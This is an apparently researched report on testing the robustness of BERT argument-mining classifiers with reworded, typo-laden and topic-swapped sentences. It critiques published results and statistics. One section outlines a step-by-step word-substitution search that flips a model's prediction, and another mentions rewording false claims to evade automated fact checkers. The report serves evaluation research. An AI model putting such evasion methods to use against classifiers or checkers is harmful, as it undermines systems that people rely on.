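If an edit doesn't change the correct label, it can only make a right prediction wrong by changing the prediction. So accuracy can't drop by more than the share of predictions that change.

To derive this, let rᵢ be 1 if the model is right on the original sentence and 0 otherwise, let r′ᵢ be the same for the edited sentence, and let dᵢ be 1 if the prediction changed. If the prediction stayed the same, rᵢ and r′ᵢ are equal. If it changed, they differ by at most 1. For every sentence, then, |rᵢ − r′ᵢ| ≤ dᵢ, and averaging over all sentences gives

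|A − A′| ≤ 1 − C.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) applies the same step to two models, using the triangle inequality. Each model's error rate is the distance from its predictions to the true labels, and the churn is the distance between the two sets of predictions. The share of predictions that change after an edit is also at most the sum of the error rates before and after it, because a prediction can't change unless it was wrong either before or after the edit. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves this upper limit for pairs of models.

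The check works for accuracy but not for macro F1. In the ten-sentence example at the start of this report, changing one prediction (10% of the total) raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.70.

Sofi and colleagues reported both accuracy drops and consistency for six edits that are supposed to preserve the label. The percentage of changed predictions in the table is 100 minus the consistency.

| Edit | UKP: accuracy drop (points) | UKP: changed predictions (%) | IBM: accuracy drop (points) | IBM: changed predictions (%) |
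|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove one punctuation mark | 0.18 | 0.92 | 8.56 | 4.81 |
| Remove all punctuation | 0.47 | 2.24 | 8.31 | 5.01 |
| One typo | 1.26 | 6.76 | 2.08 | 4.99 |
| Two typos | 3.52 | 13.27 | 4.16 | 9.68 |
| Three typos | 5.69 | 18.09 | 5.72 | 13.29 |
| Make or expand contractions | 1.67 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 0.53 |

All six UKP rows satisfy the bound, but three of the IBM rows break it. When one punctuation mark was added or removed, about 1,400 of the 29,429 IBM predictions changed, but the drop in accuracy implies about 2,500 more errors. For contractions, 22 predictions changed, but the drop implies 98 more errors.

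Either the two sets of results rest on different inputs, baselines or trained models, or some of the numbers are wrong. A mismatched baseline could explain the discrepancy for contractions. That edit applies to only 4,182 IBM sentences, and if Sofi and colleagues subtracted the accuracy on the edited sentences from the accuracy on the whole dataset, the difference would include any gap in difficulty between those sentences and the rest. This can't explain the punctuation discrepancy, because the edited set for punctuation is as large as the corpus.

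Sofi and colleagues conclude from the drops that the IBM model is sensitive to punctuation. The consistency scores give much weaker support for this. When Mayer and colleagues removed all punctuation from the older IBM corpus, under 3% of predictions on arguments changed, and almost none on non-arguments. Until someone reruns the test, the drops of more than 8 points are best left out of any comparison.

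### Training sentences in the edited sets

Sofi and colleagues may also have tested their model on altered versions of its training sentences. They set aside 15% of the IBM corpus for testing, or about 4,400 sentences, but they list 29,429 edited sentences for punctuation and the same number for typos, which is the entire corpus. They say they applied each function to "the original dataset", though their definition would also allow them to edit only part of it. On the plainest reading, they edited all of it, so 70% of the edited IBM sentences come from the training set.

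Alternatively, they may have edited the whole corpus, scored only the test portion, and listed the number of sentences they generated. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle this. Its results table also lists 53,867 sentences for synonym replacement on both corpora, which suggests a copying error.

If the edited sets do include training sentences, the consistency scores are probably too high, because a model tends to be more confident about sentences it was trained on, and a typo is less likely to change a confident prediction. The effect on the accuracy drop depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 83.4% that the model scored on held-out sentences, training sentences would raise the edited accuracy and make the drop too small, or even turn it into a gain. Three IBM edits did raise accuracy, the largest by 3.17 points. But training sentences would make the 8.56-point drop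 for punctuation harder to explain, so they can't account for all the results.

### Choices for a tester

Splitting the data before editing anything is the safest way to keep training sentences out of the test. Mayer and colleagues counted only edits of test sentences in their success rates and used edits of training sentences only for retraining. Choices about which edits to use, or how strong to make them, should rely on a separate set of tuning sentences.

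A tester should then have people label a sample of the edited sentences, since the accuracy drop is calculated as if Y′ were correct. If 5% of supposedly label-preserving edits change the label, a perfect model would lose 5 points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a significant portion of such edits do change the label. In *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the general testing toolkit whose method Sofi and colleagues follow, native speakers rated edited texts for plausibility and grammar, but a sentence can pass both checks and still need a new label. Sofi and colleagues checked ten examples for the tests that edit the motion. Ten is too few, because if one edit in ten is faulty, a sample of ten will contain no faulty edits about 35% of the time.

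One training run isn't enough either, and Sofi and colleagues report no repeats. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changes some predictions on unedited text. The tester can't work out how many from accuracy alone, but can measure it by comparing two runs' predictions on the original test sentences. If retraining changes 8% of predictions and an edit changes 5%, the edit is less disruptive than retraining. The tester should calculate the drop in score within each run, then report the average and spread across runs.

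Comparing each edited sentence with its own original also makes the test more precise. Suppose that the two-typo result came from 1,000 test sentences, and that the typos spoiled the predictions for 8.4% of them and repaired those for 4.9%. If the original and edited scores are treated as unrelated samples, the 3.52-point drop has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so it could easily be chance. With pairing, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the drop is three times as large. Significance then depends on the predictions that changed. According to Cormier and colleagues, at least 9 of 10 changes, or 59 of 100, must go the same way to be significant at the 5% level. Their calculation assumes that the changes are independent, so ten edits of one sentence should not be counted as ten separate tests.

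When each sentence has several edits, the tester also has to choose between average and worst-case accuracy. Average accuracy is taken over all the edits of a sentence, while worst-case accuracy counts a sentence as correct only if the model is right on every version of it. The two can differ greatly. Mayer and colleagues made about 12 noun replacements per UKP sentence, and about 14% of the replacements in supporting arguments changed the prediction. If every such argument had 12 replacements, the share with at least one changed prediction could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, depending on whether the changes are concentrated in a few arguments or spread over all of them. The average is a reasonable guide to ordinary typing errors, and the worst case to deliberate attacks. Even the worst case covers only the edits the tester tried. *TextFlint* therefore separates transformations, which are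 made without using the model, from attacks, which use the model's scores to search for an edit that changes its prediction.

Finally, a paper should report the original score next to the drop, calculated on the same sentences. Gui and colleagues do this. In their test on restaurant reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.44% to 37.17% under one edit and from 90.55% to 52.46% under another. The starting scores differ because one edit produced 847 test items and the other 582. Sofi and colleagues don't report the original accuracy on the 4,182 IBM sentences with contractions, so readers can't tell whether the 2.35-point drop came from the edit or from the choice of sentences.

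## Rewording that should leave the label unchanged

A classifier that recognizes arguments should give the same label to two sentences that make the same point in different words. Mayer and colleagues tested this in 2020 with eight kinds of edit on the UKP corpus and the older IBM corpus. In 2022, Sofi and colleagues used twelve label-preserving functions, most of them on both UKP and the newer IBM corpus. Both studies tested the smaller, "base" version of BERT. Their edits range from a single character to the whole sentence, and some reword only the topic that the model receives with the sentence. The table shows one pair from these studies for each kind of edit.

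| What changes | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Milton Friedman called them a form of discrimination against low-skilled workers | Milton Friedman calledt hem a form of discriminatio nagainst lwo-skilled workers |
| Punctuation | some minimum-wage workers are middle-class teenagers | some minimumwage workers are middleclass teenagers |
| An adverb | It is possible to fuel nuclear power plants | It is totally possible to fuel nuclear power plants |
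| A noun | the opportunity to produce clones of themselves | the chance to produce clones of themselves |
| A name | According to FBI statistics | According to U.S. Bureau of Investigation statistics |
| A verb form | You really want your kids on that? | You really wanting your kids on that? |
| The whole sentence | the choice to remove the challenges that will come with a pregnancy | the option to overcome the difficulties of pregnancy |
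| The topic | death penalty | capital punishment |
| The motion | Private universities should be banned | We should ban private universities |

### Characters and punctuation

In the example from Sofi and colleagues, the typos swap neighbouring characters, one of which can be a space, as in "calledt hem". BERT breaks words outside its vocabulary into fragments, so a single swap can turn a familiar word into several meaningless pieces. Among the errors, Sofi and colleagues found shorter arguments that the model classified correctly with one typo and wrongly with two. A longer sentence probably keeps enough words intact for the model to classify it correctly.

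*Catch Me If You Can* (2022) tests stance detection models on tweets edited by hand to mislead them. Typos misled both BERT and a version of RoBERTa trained on Twitter text. The researchers suggest that training on noisy tweets helped the Twitter model handle typos better than BERT did.

The two argument classification studies found different effects from deleting punctuation. When Mayer and colleagues deleted all of it from UKP sentences on familiar topics, predictions changed for 8.86% of supporting arguments, 9.74% of opposing arguments and 4.21% of non-arguments, or about 6.5% overall when weighted by how common each label is in the corpus. Sofi and colleagues found that only 2.24% of predictions changed, although they also deleted hyphens, which fused words, as in "minimumwage".

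Differences in training may explain part of this, as may the training sentences that Sofi and colleagues seem to have left in their edited sets. Mayer's figure is probably more reliable because it comes only from test sentences.

### Single words

Six of the eight edits in Mayer's experiment work on words or names. Each edited sentence differs from its original in one place only.

- Nouns: replace a noun with a hyponym, a word for a more specific kind of the same thing.
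- Adjectives: replace an adjective with a synonym from WordNet, a large lexical database.
- Named entities: replace a person, place, organization or other name with the most similar name from the same category.
- Scalar adverbs: add or replace a word of degree, such as "considerably" or "largely".
- Speculative adverbs: add a word such as "certainly" or "indeed" before a verb.
- Conjunctions: put a word such as "furthermore" or "nonetheless" at the start of the sentence.

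The method makes a new copy of the sentence for each word it can change, so the number of edits per sentence varies. The next table gives the success rates in percent on UKP topics that were in the model's training data. The last column comes from a study in which people compared the original and edited sentences.

| Edit | Edits per UKP sentence | Supporting | Opposing | No argument | Meaning kept, according to people |
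|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 12.19 | 13.91 | 14.56 | 7.35 | 47.47 |
| Adjectives | 2.12 | 10.90 | 10.02 | 6.70 | 61.04 |
| Remove punctuation | 1 | 8.86 | 9.74 | 4.21 | not asked |
| Named entities | 3.11 | 7.06 | 7.30 | 2.02 | 71.3 |
| Speculative adverbs | 1.67 | 6.31 | 6.89 | 2.99 | 57.82 |
| Scalar adverbs | 3.94 | 5.87 | 7.15 | 3.41 | at most 42.67 |
| Conjunctions | 2.69 | 5.87 | 7.29 | 4.33 | 93.68 |
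| Reword the topic | 4.25 per topic | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.29 | not asked |

On unseen UKP topics, the edits mostly changed slightly more of the predictions on arguments. The largest increase was for conjunction edits, which changed 9.66% of predictions on supporting arguments, up from 5.87%. Mayer and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence on new topics. Their IBM model was much steadier. Noun replacement changed 8.43% of its predictions on evidence sentences, no other edit reached 4%, and the edits changed almost none of its predictions on other sentences. Mayer and colleagues suspect this is because the IBM sentences are more uniform in structure.

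In every row, predictions on arguments change more often than predictions on non-arguments. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the model learns patterns typical of arguments, while "no argument" covers everything else and has no pattern to disturb. A simpler possible explanation is that the model defaults to "no argument" when it finds no strong sign of another label, because non-arguments make up 56% of UKP. An edit that damages such a sign would then push the prediction towards "no argument".

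Either way, an argument is more likely than a non-argument to get a new label after a rewording. But in a collection where arguments are rare, most of the changed predictions would be on non-arguments. For example, if 20 of 1,000 sentences were arguments and each sentence got one noun edit, then at the rates in the table the predictions would change for about 3 arguments and 72 non-arguments.

The word edits of Sofi and colleagues look far less harmful. On UKP, synonyms lowered accuracy by 0.97 points, changed verb forms by 0.94 and replaced entities by 0.44. However, they give no consistency scores for these edits. Their synonyms should also be better, because they used a tool that picks words to fit the context, while Mayer's list-based method doesn't check whether a synonym suits the sentence.

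One of their entity edits changes the year from 2012 to 1934 in a sentence that compares American inequality in that year with the 1920s. The edited claim is probably false, but its label should stay the same because the sentence still argues for a higher minimum wage, even if badly. People who check such edits should therefore ignore whether the sentence is true.

### Did the edits keep the meaning?

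Mayer and colleagues asked 31 people, mostly fluent non-native speakers of English with a master's degree or doctorate, to each compare 72 pairs of sentences. For each pair, participants could answer that the meaning was the same, that it was different, or that the edited sentence was nonsensical or ungrammatical. Mayer and colleagues sometimes report the share for "meaningful" and sometimes for "same meaning", so the last column of the table may mix two answers.

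Edits that added a conjunction almost always passed. Over half of the noun replacements failed because the new noun was too specific or unrelated to the topic. Participants often didn't recognize the new names, especially acronyms. Many scalar adverbs were put in the wrong place or before a word that doesn't come in degrees, as in "fairly mandatory".

A changed prediction is evidence of a weakness only if the old label is still correct. In the school uniforms example, replacing "money" with the more specific "pocket money" in the clause "they cost families money every September" makes the cost sound trivial, so the clause hardly works as a reason against uniforms any more. A model that then predicts "no argument" may well be right, but its prediction is still included in the success rate as a successful attack. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge this problem for nouns and don't consider that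 result fully reliable.

*Stance Detection Benchmark* (2020) corrects for faulty edits by multiplying an attack's effect by the share of valid edits. The effect of one paraphrase attack falls from 38.0 to 24.0 because only 63.2% of the paraphrases were valid. Applied to opposing arguments in Mayer's table, the same correction gives 14.56 × 0.4747 = 6.9% for nouns and 7.29 × 0.9368 = 6.8% for conjunctions. Noun replacement, which seemed twice as effective before the correction, has almost no lead after it.

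Even this correction may be too generous to the noun attack, because it assumes that faulty edits change predictions no more often than valid ones. In practice they probably do so more often. Without that assumption, we can still work out the least that valid edits must have achieved. If a share s of edits changed the prediction and a share v kept the meaning, then at most 1 − v of the edits were faulty, and at least

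s − (1 − v)

of all edits both kept the meaning and changed the prediction. For nouns this is below zero, so every one of the changes could have come from a faulty edit. For conjunctions before opposing arguments on new topics, it is 9.52 − 6.32, or about 3.2%. The figure is small, and it rests on the few dozen pairs that people judged, but it suggests that the model really does react to a word like "furthermore" that has no bearing on the label.

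Asking whether an edit preserves meaning is also stricter than the task requires, because only the label has to stay the same. Participants often rejected speculative adverbs because these words changed how certain the evidence sounded. Mayer and colleagues kept these edits, reasoning that uncertain evidence still counts as an argument. They are right that the label doesn't change, so the study's 57.82% understates how many of these edits are fair tests.

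For argument mining, it would be better for annotators to label the edited sentence under the corpus guidelines without seeing the original. Automatic checks, such as counting the words two versions share, are faster but may miss problems in larger edits. Kamp and colleagues therefore checked all their edited examples by hand.

### Whole sentences

Back-translation rewords a whole sentence by machine-translating it into another language and then back into English, which usually changes both the words and the structure. Sofi and colleagues did this through three languages.

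| Route | UKP: change in accuracy (points) | IBM: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English, French, English | −2.56 | +3.17 |
| English, Russian, English | −5.88 | −4.23 |
| English, Arabic, English | −11.25 | −3.75 |

Sofi and colleagues expected French to do the least damage because it is the closest of the three languages to English. The Arabic drop on UKP is by far their largest for any label-preserving edit, but it doesn't show that the model handles paraphrases badly. They noticed that the model failed, in all three languages, where the translation added noise and the argument lost its meaning, but they don't say how often that happened.

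Back-translation wouldn't have to change labels very often to distort the results. Arguments make up 44% of UKP. If translating them into Arabic and back turned a quarter of them into non-arguments, a perfect model would correctly relabel 11% of the corpus, and its measured accuracy would drop by 11 points.

The pregnancy example in the first table, which Sofi and colleagues printed to illustrate the method, shows how easily this can happen. In the original, "the choice to remove the challenges that will come with a pregnancy" clearly refers to abortion. The reworded version, "the option to overcome the difficulties of pregnancy", could just as well refer to medical care or parental leave, so the sentence no longer clearly supports abortion rights.

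Mayer and colleagues also tried a program that generates paraphrases, but left it out because most of its output on argument sentences was ungrammatical. Paraphrases written by people seem much easier for the models. In *Catch Me If You Can*, rewording a tweet by hand usually left the prediction unchanged, even when the new version used idioms. BERT had classified most of those tweets correctly before they were reworded, so the test may have favoured sentences on which it was already confident.

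### The topic or the motion

A model for topic-dependent classification takes both a topic and a sentence as input, so a tester can reword only the topic. Sofi and colleagues did this with the motions in the IBM corpus.

| Edit | Original | Edited | Motions covered | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the syntax | Private universities should be banned | We should ban private universities | 221 | 5.65 |
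| Synonym for the topic | We should ban alternative medicine | We should ban naturopathy | 63 | 5.39 |
| Opposite verb | We should prohibit flag burning | We should permit flag burning | 86 | 4.46 |
| Add or replace an adverb | We should ban lotteries | We should absolutely ban lotteries | 221 | 4.34 |
| Add "not" | We should subsidize cultivation of tobacco | We should not subsidize cultivation of tobacco | 221 | 4.20 |
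| Synonym for the verb | We should abolish the monarchy | We should get rid of the monarchy | 205 | 2.64 |

Negating a motion preserves the label in the IBM corpus only because its two labels don't distinguish supporting from opposing arguments. Evidence for subsidizing tobacco is evidence against not subsidizing it, and both count as "argument". With UKP's three labels, the same edit would change the label of every supporting argument to opposing.

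The drops are hard to interpret. Inverting the syntax doesn't change the meaning, yet it lowers the score more than negating the motion or replacing its verb with the opposite. Five of the six drops also lie within a point and a half of each other. A mismatch between the original and edited scores would produce this pattern. The punctuation test on the same corpus gives reason to suspect one, because its accuracy drop exceeded the upper limit by 3.75 points. An error of that size would account for most of the drops in the table. Consistency scores for the motion tests would show whether the scores are mismatched, but the paper doesn't report any.

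The synonym test also seems to contradict Mayer's result. A synonym for the topic cost 5.39 points of accuracy in one study, while in the other, alternative wordings of the topic changed at most 1.33% of predictions. The different measures can't explain this, since a drop of 5.39 points means that at least 5.39% of the predictions changed. But the tests differ in several other ways:

- **How they found alternatives.** Mayer and colleagues drew up a list for each topic. Sofi and colleagues used software that measures the similarity of phrases and kept the best match above 80%. It replaced "fraternities" with "sororities" and "wealth distribution" with "progressive taxation". "Naturopathy" is only one kind of alternative medicine, so a sentence about acupuncture is evidence on the original motion but not on the new one.
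- **Which sentences they used.** Sofi's synonyms cover only 63 of the 221 motions. As with contractions, part of the drop may come from harder sentences and not from the edit.
- **What the model had seen.** If Sofi's edited set did include training sentences, the edit replaced a familiar motion with an unfamiliar one. They themselves attribute the drop to topics that the model had not met in training. In Mayer's cross-topic tests, the original wording was just as new as the alternative. Novelty can't be the whole story, however, because rewording had little effect on familiar UKP topics as well.

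A tiny topic effect isn't always a good sign either, since a model that ignored the topic entirely would have a success rate of zero. Mayer's IBM model may be doing this, because BERT does almost as well on that corpus without the topic. The topic matters much more on UKP, so the low success rate there is more encouraging. The UKP model still needs to be tested with unrelated topics, to check that it changes its answer when it should.

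### From an average edit to the worst one

To judge how well a model withstands a deliberate attacker, we need the share of sentences with at least one successful edit. Mayer and colleagues don't report that share, and their averages only narrow it down to a range.

For noun edits of opposing arguments, with a success rate of 14.56% and exactly 12 edits per sentence, the range runs from about 15% to 100%. Where the true share falls depends on how the successes are distributed:

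- If the successes cluster completely, all 12 edits work on some sentences and none work on the others. The share of vulnerable sentences is then 14.56%.
- If the edits are independent, the share is 1 − (1 − 0.1456)¹², or about 85%.
- If the successes are spread as evenly as possible, every sentence has at least one, because there are 12 × 0.1456, or about 1.75, successes per sentence.

Successful edits are likely to cluster somewhat, because all edits of a sentence start from the same prediction, and many will change it if the model was nearly undecided. Suppose that a fifth of the sentences are close to the threshold and 65% of their edits change the prediction, compared with 2% for the rest. The average is then 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 14.6%, almost exactly Mayer's figure. With 12 edits per sentence, nearly every sentence in the first group has at least one successful edit, and so do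 1 − 0.98¹², or 22%, of the others, which makes 37% of all sentences vulnerable. The two groups are invented, but they show that the worst case can be well above the average even with strong clustering.

All of these figures treat the noun edits as valid, but only 47.47% of them passed the user study. Counting only that share would leave about 5.7 valid edits per sentence and lower the independent estimate from 85% to 59%, assuming that valid edits succeed as often as faulty ones. Conjunction edits give a more trustworthy range. With about 2.7 edits per sentence and a success rate of 7.29%, about 7% of opposing arguments would be vulnerable if the successful edits were completely clustered, and 18% if edits succeeded independently.

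Testers can find the true share from the existing results by grouping the edited sentences by original, discarding the invalid ones, and counting the originals with at least one changed prediction. The result is also worth reporting by sentence length, because longer sentences contain more nouns and so give an attacker more chances.

### Searching for a rewording that works

Mayer and Sofi fixed their edits before looking at the model's answers, whereas an attacker can use each answer to choose the next edit. Such a search typically goes like this:

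1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's probability for its current label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. Take the most important word and try a set of replacements with similar meanings, discarding those that don't fit the sentence.
3. Keep the replacement that lowers the probability most. If the prediction has changed, stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the edited sentence and go on to the next most important word.

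Suppose a two-label model gives "they spare poorer pupils the daily comparison of clothes" a probability of 0.80 of being an argument. Changing "spare" to "save" lowers the probability to 0.68, also changing "pupils" to "students" lowers it to 0.57, and also changing "daily" to "everyday" lowers it to 0.46, which changes the label to "no argument". If none of these edits changes the label on its own, a test that applies them separately from a fixed list of one-word edits would find no label change for this sentence.

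Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known attack of this kind, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. They used it successfully against BERT and two older types of network, on text classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, so attacking a single sentence takes little computation.

Searching for rewordings that change a model's prediction tests its resistance to a determined person better than a fixed list does, but it has two disadvantages. First, it produces different sentences for each model, while a fixed list lets several models be tested on the same text. Second, small errors in meaning accumulate. If each adjective synonym has a 61% chance of being acceptable, as in Mayer's user study, and the chances are independent, only 23% of sentences with three such replacements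 would be acceptable. Mayer and colleagues knew of an attack that keeps replacing words until the prediction changes, but they replaced only one word at a time to avoid producing nonsense. They left combined edits and paraphrase attacks to future work.

Nobody seems to have continued that work since 2022. There appears to be no published test that runs a search of this kind against an argument mining model, or that uses a language model to reword the test sentences for one. The nearest recent study, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), tests newer systems on UKP, where GPT-5.2 reached an accuracy of 78.0%. However, it rewords only the instructions to the model, not the sentences being classified, so the score doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would change its answer if someone reworded the argument.

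Results from other tasks suggest that language models, at least small ones, are still worth testing on reworded text. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about seven billion parameters each, were 6 to 10 points less accurate on a paraphrased version of ARC, a set of school science questions, than on the original.

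Language models could also write much better paraphrases than the program that Mayer and colleagues abandoned in 2020, but fluent rewriting can change the label without anyone noticing. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), a model rewrote offensive arguments to make them more civil. Some annotators noted that, in rare cases, the rewrite reversed or neutralized the writer's stance, sometimes just by replacing "not" with "is" or by adding counterarguments. Short arguments were affected most, so the risk may be higher for UKP and the IBM corpora, whose items are single sentences.

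The same problem arises in fact checking, where attackers use language models to reword a false claim so that an automatic checker no longer rejects it. According to *AtomEval* (2026), the usual success rate can substantially overstate how well such attacks work, because it counts rewrites that no longer make the same claim. Likewise, a rewrite that fools an argument mining model should count as a success only if people who apply the corpus guidelines still give it the original label.

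## Edits that remove or displace the argument

A model that predicts "no argument" for every input passes every label-preserving test and is right on 56% of the UKP corpus. To catch such a model, a tester has to make edits that change the correct label, for example by deleting the reason from an argument, and check that the prediction changes too.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an edited input fickle if the model changes its prediction when it shouldn't, and obstinate if the model keeps its prediction when it should change it. One of their BERT models judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates. When the researchers replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one question, the model still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose from 92% to 98%.

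Training a model to tolerate rewording can make it more likely to miss edits that change the meaning. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with random synonym replacements. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of an attack that swaps in an antonym rose from 56% to 63% (56% to 67% with RoBERTa). Testing with synonyms alone would have shown a large gain in robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) reports a similar gap on the same task, using test sentences that two annotators edited by hand. The prompted models lost little accuracy when the label stayed the same and much more when it changed.

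### Swapping the topic

Three of the functions that Sofi and colleagues wrote for argument classification are meant to turn arguments into non-arguments. The researchers ran two of the three in two versions each.

| Edit | Corpus | Edited items | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair the sentence with another topic | UKP | 25,492 | 8.99 |
| Remove the evidence | UKP | 5,963 | 45.77 |
| Remove the evidence, score only the change in confidence | UKP | 5,963 | 11.83 |
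| Replace the motion with a similar one | IBM | 29,429 | 16.91 |
| Replace the motion with a very different one | IBM | 29,429 | 0.82 |

These drops measure something different from the drops for typos or synonyms. Sofi and colleagues assume that "no argument" is the correct label for every edited item, so accuracy after the edit is the share of items the model labels "no argument". A model that always gave this label would gain 44 points on the topic swap.

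The score after the edit is therefore more informative than the drop. If Sofi and colleagues measured the drop from the model's 71.7% accuracy on held-out sentences, the model correctly answered "no argument" for 62.7% of the swapped pairs. A model that used the topic perfectly would score 100%, while one that ignored it would keep its old predictions and score 56% if it predicted non-arguments as often as they occur. At 62.7%, the BERT model is much closer to ignoring the topic than to using it properly. If they instead measured the drop from accuracy on the whole corpus, including training sentences, the scores before and after the swap would both be higher.

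The training data may explain the weakness. Each UKP sentence comes from a page that Google returned for the topic it is paired with, so a model is rarely trained on a good argument paired with the wrong topic. It can learn to recognize arguments about the minimum wage without using the topic in its input.

The test assumes that an argument on one UKP topic is never an argument on another, which is mostly safe. The black-market argument is an exception, since it can be made against banning either drugs or guns, but few of the 56 possible swaps among the eight topics make such overlaps likely. The original labels are a bigger worry. Sofi and colleagues illustrate the model's failure with a sentence saying that people who defend corporate America's interests oppose any increase. The model labelled it an argument against school uniforms, and they count it as an argument against the minimum wage.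 But the sentence only reports who is opposed, and the UKP definition requires evidence or reasoning, so it is hard to see the sentence as an argument on either topic.

### Cutting out the evidence

The largest drop in the paper comes from a function that shortens arguments. It deletes everything after words that often introduce a premise, such as "because", "since", "for" or "as", and everything before words that often introduce a conclusion, such as "therefore", "so" or "suggests that". This should leave an opinion without a reason. On the same baseline as before, the model answered "no argument" for only 26% of the shortened sentences.

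The function works on "Abortion is wrong because it is taking a human life", but many indicators have other uses. The table shows the rule applied to sentences that Sofi and colleagues give as examples of other edits.

| Original | Cut at | What is left | Is the argument gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "those employers, in turn, would be unable to hire as many people" | as | those employers, in turn, would be unable to hire | No, this is still a reason against a minimum wage |
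| a sentence on top incomes that ends "the widest gap between the rich and the poor since the 1920s" | since | everything except the date | No |
| "It is true, as conservative commentators often point out, that some ..." | as | It is true | Yes, but only a fragment is left |

Conclusion indicators cause the same problem. In the invented example "A study suggests that uniforms reduce bullying", the rule deletes "A study" and keeps the reason.

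Sofi and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,963 cuts failed. That total is suspiciously high, given that the UKP corpus has 11,139 arguments. If each argument produced at most one shortened sentence, the function found an indicator in more than half of them, and "for" and "as" probably account for many of those matches.

The model found an argument in about 74% of the shortened sentences, which limits how much bad labels can explain. If a share w of the sentences still contained an argument, the model was wrong on at least 74% − w. Even if that share was half, the model was wrong on at least 24% of all the shortened sentences, or about half of those that no longer contained an argument. So it probably misses the removal of evidence quite often, but the 45.77-point figure doesn't measure how often.

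The confidence version is more lenient because it counts a success whenever the model's probability for "no argument" rises after the cut. Subtracting the drop from the same baseline gives a success rate of about 60%, compared with 50% for a model whose confidence moved at random.

A language model can recognize a sentence that it should leave alone, which a word list can't do. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) includes a prompt for changing the strength of the evidence in text from UK parliamentary debates while keeping the stance the same. The model must first mark an explicit passage, such as a cited source or a stated risk, and return nothing if it finds no suitable one. People still need to check the output. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited papers to make them unsound,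 and annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits did so. Assuming that every edit worked would therefore mislabel about one in ten.

### Replacing the motion

On the IBM corpus, Sofi and colleagues replaced each motion with the most similar or the most different one in the dataset, according to a measure of similarity between the motions' main concepts. (In their printed examples the two seem to have changed places, with "Tattoos should be banned" as the similar counterpart of "We should fight global warming".)

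Sofi and colleagues concede that similar motions, such as banning lotteries and banning casinos, can share arguments. A sentence about gambling addiction is evidence on both, so a model that still answers "argument" is right, but the test counts it as wrong. They say the test needs more work before anyone can rely on it.

The score is also odd. If the drop of 16.91 points is measured from the model's held-out accuracy of 83.4%, the model found an argument in a third of the sentences paired with a similar motion, although only 23% of the sentences in the corpus are evidence on their original motion. Either the model predicts "argument" far too often, or this baseline is wrong, as it may also be for the punctuation tests on this corpus.

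The test with very different motions is easy because of how IBM collected the sentences, so the small drop is not very reassuring. Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Corpus Wide Argument Mining* that every search query required the topic to appear in the sentence. After a swap to a distant motion, a model can reject the pair because the sentence names something else. A harder test would use a motion with similar vocabulary to which the sentence is clearly irrelevant. For example, "Lottery profits pay for village halls" is a reason to keep lotteries but has no bearing on casinos. Choosing such pairs requires a person to read each one.

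### Announcing phrases, added sentences and missing context

Kamp and colleagues built or checked their edited sentences by hand, which avoids most of these labelling problems. They wanted to know whether BERT becomes more robust when trained on token labels instead of sentence labels. A model trained on sentence labels learns only that "he thinks that uniforms stifle creativity" is an argument, and may come to treat "he thinks that" as part of the reason, whereas token labels mark those three words as separate from the reason.

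Three edit tests used sentences about gun control and school uniforms, topics absent from the training data. Supporting and opposing arguments were given the same label.

- **T1, announcing phrases (200 pairs).** They kept a phrase that announces an argument and replaced the argument with text that gives no reason, as in "Pro-abortion politicians think that the debate has become very delicate". The correct label changes from "argument" to "no argument".
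- **T2, an added sentence (100 pairs).** They joined an argument to a non-argumentative sentence on the same topic with the words "and besides,". The correct label is still "argument".
- **T3, missing context (200 pairs).** They deleted the non-argumentative part of a sentence and kept the argument, which had to be a well-formed sentence on its own. The label again stays the same.

The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The extra output layer discourages a token-level model from breaking arguments into single words.

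| Model | T1 before | T1 after | T2 before | T2 after | T3 before | T3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 87.5 (1.8) | 83.2 (3.3) | 76.0 (3.5) | 83.0 (3.7) | 76.0 (2.2) | 68.3 (3.7) |
| Token-level, extra layer | 87.8 (2.1) | 85.6 (2.4) | 79.0 (1.5) | 76.0 (2.8) | 74.0 (3.6) | 67.2 (2.3) |
| Sentence-level | 83.5 (3.4) | 80.8 (5.3) | 63.8 (5.9) | 64.0 (6.4) | 65.2 (4.7) | 57.6 (3.4) |

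Kamp and colleagues conclude that token-level models are generally more robust, but in their results these models were more accurate without consistently losing less. Both token-level models scored higher than the sentence-level model in all six columns, and by 8 points or more on T2 and T3. On T1 the sentence-level model lost 2.7 points, while the token-level models lost 4.3 and 2.2. On T3 the three models lost 7.7, 6.8 and 7.6 points. On T2 the sentence-level model's score barely changed.

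Scores vary too much between training runs to tell these drops apart. The sentence-level model's drop differs from that of the model with the extra layer by 0.5 points on T1 and 0.8 points on T3. Kamp and colleagues don't report how the drop itself varied, but if the before and after scores vary independently, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points. They also compare relative losses, where the sentence-level model looks worse on T3, at 11.7% against 10.1% and 9.2% for the others, largely because it starts from a lower score.

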